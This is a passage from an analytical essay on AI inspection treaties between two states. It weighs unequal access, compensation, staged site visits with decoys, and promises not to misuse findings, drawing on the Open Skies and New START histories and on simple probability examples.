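Such payments would also give S a reason to build up its hacking capability before negotiations, because W would owe more if S's hackers seemed more dangerous. Some forms of payment would make the original problem worse. If W sold S more advanced chips, S could make better use of a stolen model. Market access is safer because it adds little to S's ability to exploit findings.

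This could be a practical difficulty for Washington. If China is better placed to steal weights, the United States is less able to exploit what it learns in that respect, and Chinese negotiators might well ask for chips.

Governments may also have to compensate their own officials for supporting an agreement. According to Perkovich, American presidents usually win military support for arms control by funding weapons that the treaty does not limit. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the missile talks with Moscow had become a way to push Congress into more arms spending. An intelligence service that disliked foreign inspectors might want a larger hacking budget in return for its support. If W's service got the money, the gap between the two states' exploitation rates would shrink, but the sum of those rates would rise, leaving less room for an agreement.

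### Opening up in stages

W could also suggest starting with sites that matter little, such as an office with no model weights, and opening more important ones as trust grows. Both sides could easily check each step against an agreed list of sites. People in S who want to know soon whether W's best models are safe would object, because they would learn almost nothing about that from a well-guarded office.

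S and W could also make the stages more intrusive, starting with scheduled visits, then allowing inspections at short notice when one side suspects a violation, and finally letting inspectors stay at a site permanently. Wasil and colleagues mention all three arrangements.

The case for stages depends on whether S's early behaviour predicts its later behaviour. Suppose W thinks there is an even chance that S is honest, meaning it would never give findings to its spies. A dishonest S would rarely misuse findings from a low-value site, because it would gain little and risk losing access to more valuable sites. The table shows how confident W could be in S's honesty after five visits with no sign of misuse.

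| Kind of site | If W notices every misuse | If W notices one misuse in five |
|---|---|---|
| Low value (a dishonest S misuses one visit in ten) | 63% | 53% |
| High value (a dishonest S misuses one visit in two) | 97% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but most others would give the same pattern. Good behaviour at a site where S has little to gain is weak evidence of its honesty, and weaker still if W would probably miss any misuse. W can learn a lot about S's honesty from early visits only if they give S access to something worth stealing, and W started small to avoid that.

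W could partly get round this by hiding a harmless decoy among the early findings, such as the name of an invented employee that it shows to nobody else. If a stranger then tried to contact that employee, W would have good reason to suspect S. The treaty would have to permit decoys, or S could accuse W of lying to its inspectors. Decoys would also catch only an intelligence service that acted quickly, and hackers as patient as the Volt Typhoon group could easily leave the findings unused for the first two or three years.

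W can also learn from early visits how expert S's inspectors are, by the questions they ask. Both sides find out whether reports leak to the press and whether disputes over equipment end in compromise. Egel and Vaynman note that joint experiments changed what American and Soviet officials believed about instruments for monitoring nuclear tests. But these experiments test the method of inspection, while W mainly doubts S's intentions.

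Stages can also stall. The Open Skies Treaty barred infrared scanners for the first few years unless both sides agreed. Members were still using only cameras at the end of 2021, long after that period, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. A long record of inspections doesn't guarantee a next stage either. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 New START inspections before the treaty broke down. W should therefore accept each stage only if it would be worthwhile even if no others followed, because S will keep whatever it learned about layout and suppliers.

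### Promising not to use findings

Finally, both states could promise not to use findings for theft, sabotage or recruitment, and not to pass them to their intelligence services. W would probably propose this, and S might agree readily, since it gives up little by making a promise that W cannot check. S's intelligence services would object to ignoring useful information, and sceptics in W would doubt that they were ignoring it.

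Article IX of the Open Skies Treaty contained such a promise, limiting members to using the images for the treaty's purposes and sharing them only with other members (Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*). Yet when the United States accused Russia of using the flights to choose targets, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said this was "not a violation per se". Justin Key Canfil, cited in *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), also thought the treaty did not prohibit it, and said there was little public evidence of it. The treaty's purposes were probably too broad for the limit to rule out much. A better promise would list the forbidden acts and name the agencies that must not see the findings.

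After the American withdrawal, Russia worried that NATO members would pass their images of Russia to Washington. Graef describes how Russia first proposed a decision by all the members, then on 22 December 2020 demanded that they accept its terms in a legally binding form before 1 January. Sixteen European states refused but were willing to keep talking, and Russia left the treaty a year later. Given the deadline, Russia may have expected a refusal. Five days before the demand, Putin had said that flights by NATO members would "make everything available to our US partners", so he might not have believed a promise not to share the images.

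Russia worried less about what Belgium could do with an aerial photograph than about what the United States could do with it. S and W would each have to consider the other's allies too, since a state with poor hackers may have an ally with excellent ones.

Separating inspectors from intelligence services would make a promise not to use findings somewhat more credible. Under Open Skies, members could reject individuals on one another's lists of flight personnel. S and W could turn away anyone who had recently worked for an intelligence service. But a service can disguise its staff, and the rule would exclude many of the best inspectors. Neutral inspectors would avoid some of these problems, if the two governments could agree on any. Each government would also need to exempt inspection findings from its own rules on reporting software flaws, which now pass reports to the intelligence services.

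A promise not to use findings is weak mainly because a breach is hard to prove. Suppose S's inspectors record a flaw at W's developer, and someone breaks in through it a few months later. S's services could have found the flaw on their own, just as two teams separately found the PHP flaw, and so could a criminal gang.

A break-in is weaker evidence of a broken promise when the side that made the promise has better spies, because they are more likely to get in without using the finding. Suppose the chance of a break-in through that flaw within a year is 2% if S keeps its promise and 5% if S passes the finding on. If W initially thought there was a 30% chance that S would break its promise, a break-in should raise that to only about 52%. With the roles reversed, W's services are weaker, so the chance of a break-in at S's developer is only 0.5% if W keeps its promise and 3.5% if it doesn't.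 If S also started at 30%, a break-in should make it about 75% sure that W cheated.

Passing on the finding raises the chance of a break-in by three percentage points in both cases, but S's own skill makes it more plausible that S broke in without the finding. A break-in would be equally incriminating for both only if the finding helped S's services four times as much as W's. Identical promises could therefore restrain W more than S, even though W wanted to restrain S.

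Penalties don't solve this. If W punished S whenever it was 52% sure of S's guilt, it would be wrong almost half the time. The treaty could instead cancel S's next visit after any break-in through a recorded flaw, whoever was responsible. But passing on a finding would raise the chance of that penalty by only three percentage points, so the rule would deter S only if S valued the visit at more than about 33 times what it gained from the finding. W might also stage a break-in to get rid of the inspectors.

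Penalties may not work even when the breach is obvious. In March 2023, the United States announced that it would withhold data on its nuclear forces until Russia resumed its New START obligations. In June it also stopped sending routine notifications, but Russia did not return to compliance.

### Small gaps and large ones

If S and W have exploitation rates of 2.2 and 1.8, an access level of 0.6 on each side is safe, because the sum of the rates multiplied by the access level is 2.4, which is less than the 2.5 an agreement would save. The gap between the rates is small, so equal quotas are better than an argument over unequal ones, and S could offset the difference by leaving a few visits unused. Compensation is hardly worth negotiating, since the two states cannot measure the gap precisely enough to set a price. A promise not to use findings has some value here, because each state can do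 about as much harm to the other and neither could easily explain away a breach. Introducing access in stages would mostly delay the benefit, although one or two practice visits would be sensible.

With rates of 4.5 and 0.5, unequal access is the only one of the four measures that directly reduces what S can do to W. S's access would have to stay below about 0.49 while W's remained at 0.6. Even with S at 0.4, W ends up with at most 4.2, compared with 3.5 without an agreement, and a loss of 0.5 from quiet thefts would use up most of that 0.7 gain. Compensation could help W here, but S can give only 0.4 before it would prefer to break the agreement, so the money would have to come from outside the deal, such as from trade. W should treat a promise not to use findings as an extra and not rely on it. Inspecting in stages would limit how much W could lose at once, provided W was prepared to stop.

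W usually won't know which of these cases it is in, so it could start with a few equal visits to less sensitive sites, study how S's inspectors work, and leave the quotas for later visits undecided.

The United States and China probably differ only modestly in their ability to exploit inspection findings, and each probably has some advantages, so a treaty that openly gave either country fewer visits would be hard to justify. Equal quotas with private restraint, and a promise that names the forbidden uses of those findings, would suit them better, though neither would have much evidence that the other was keeping its word.
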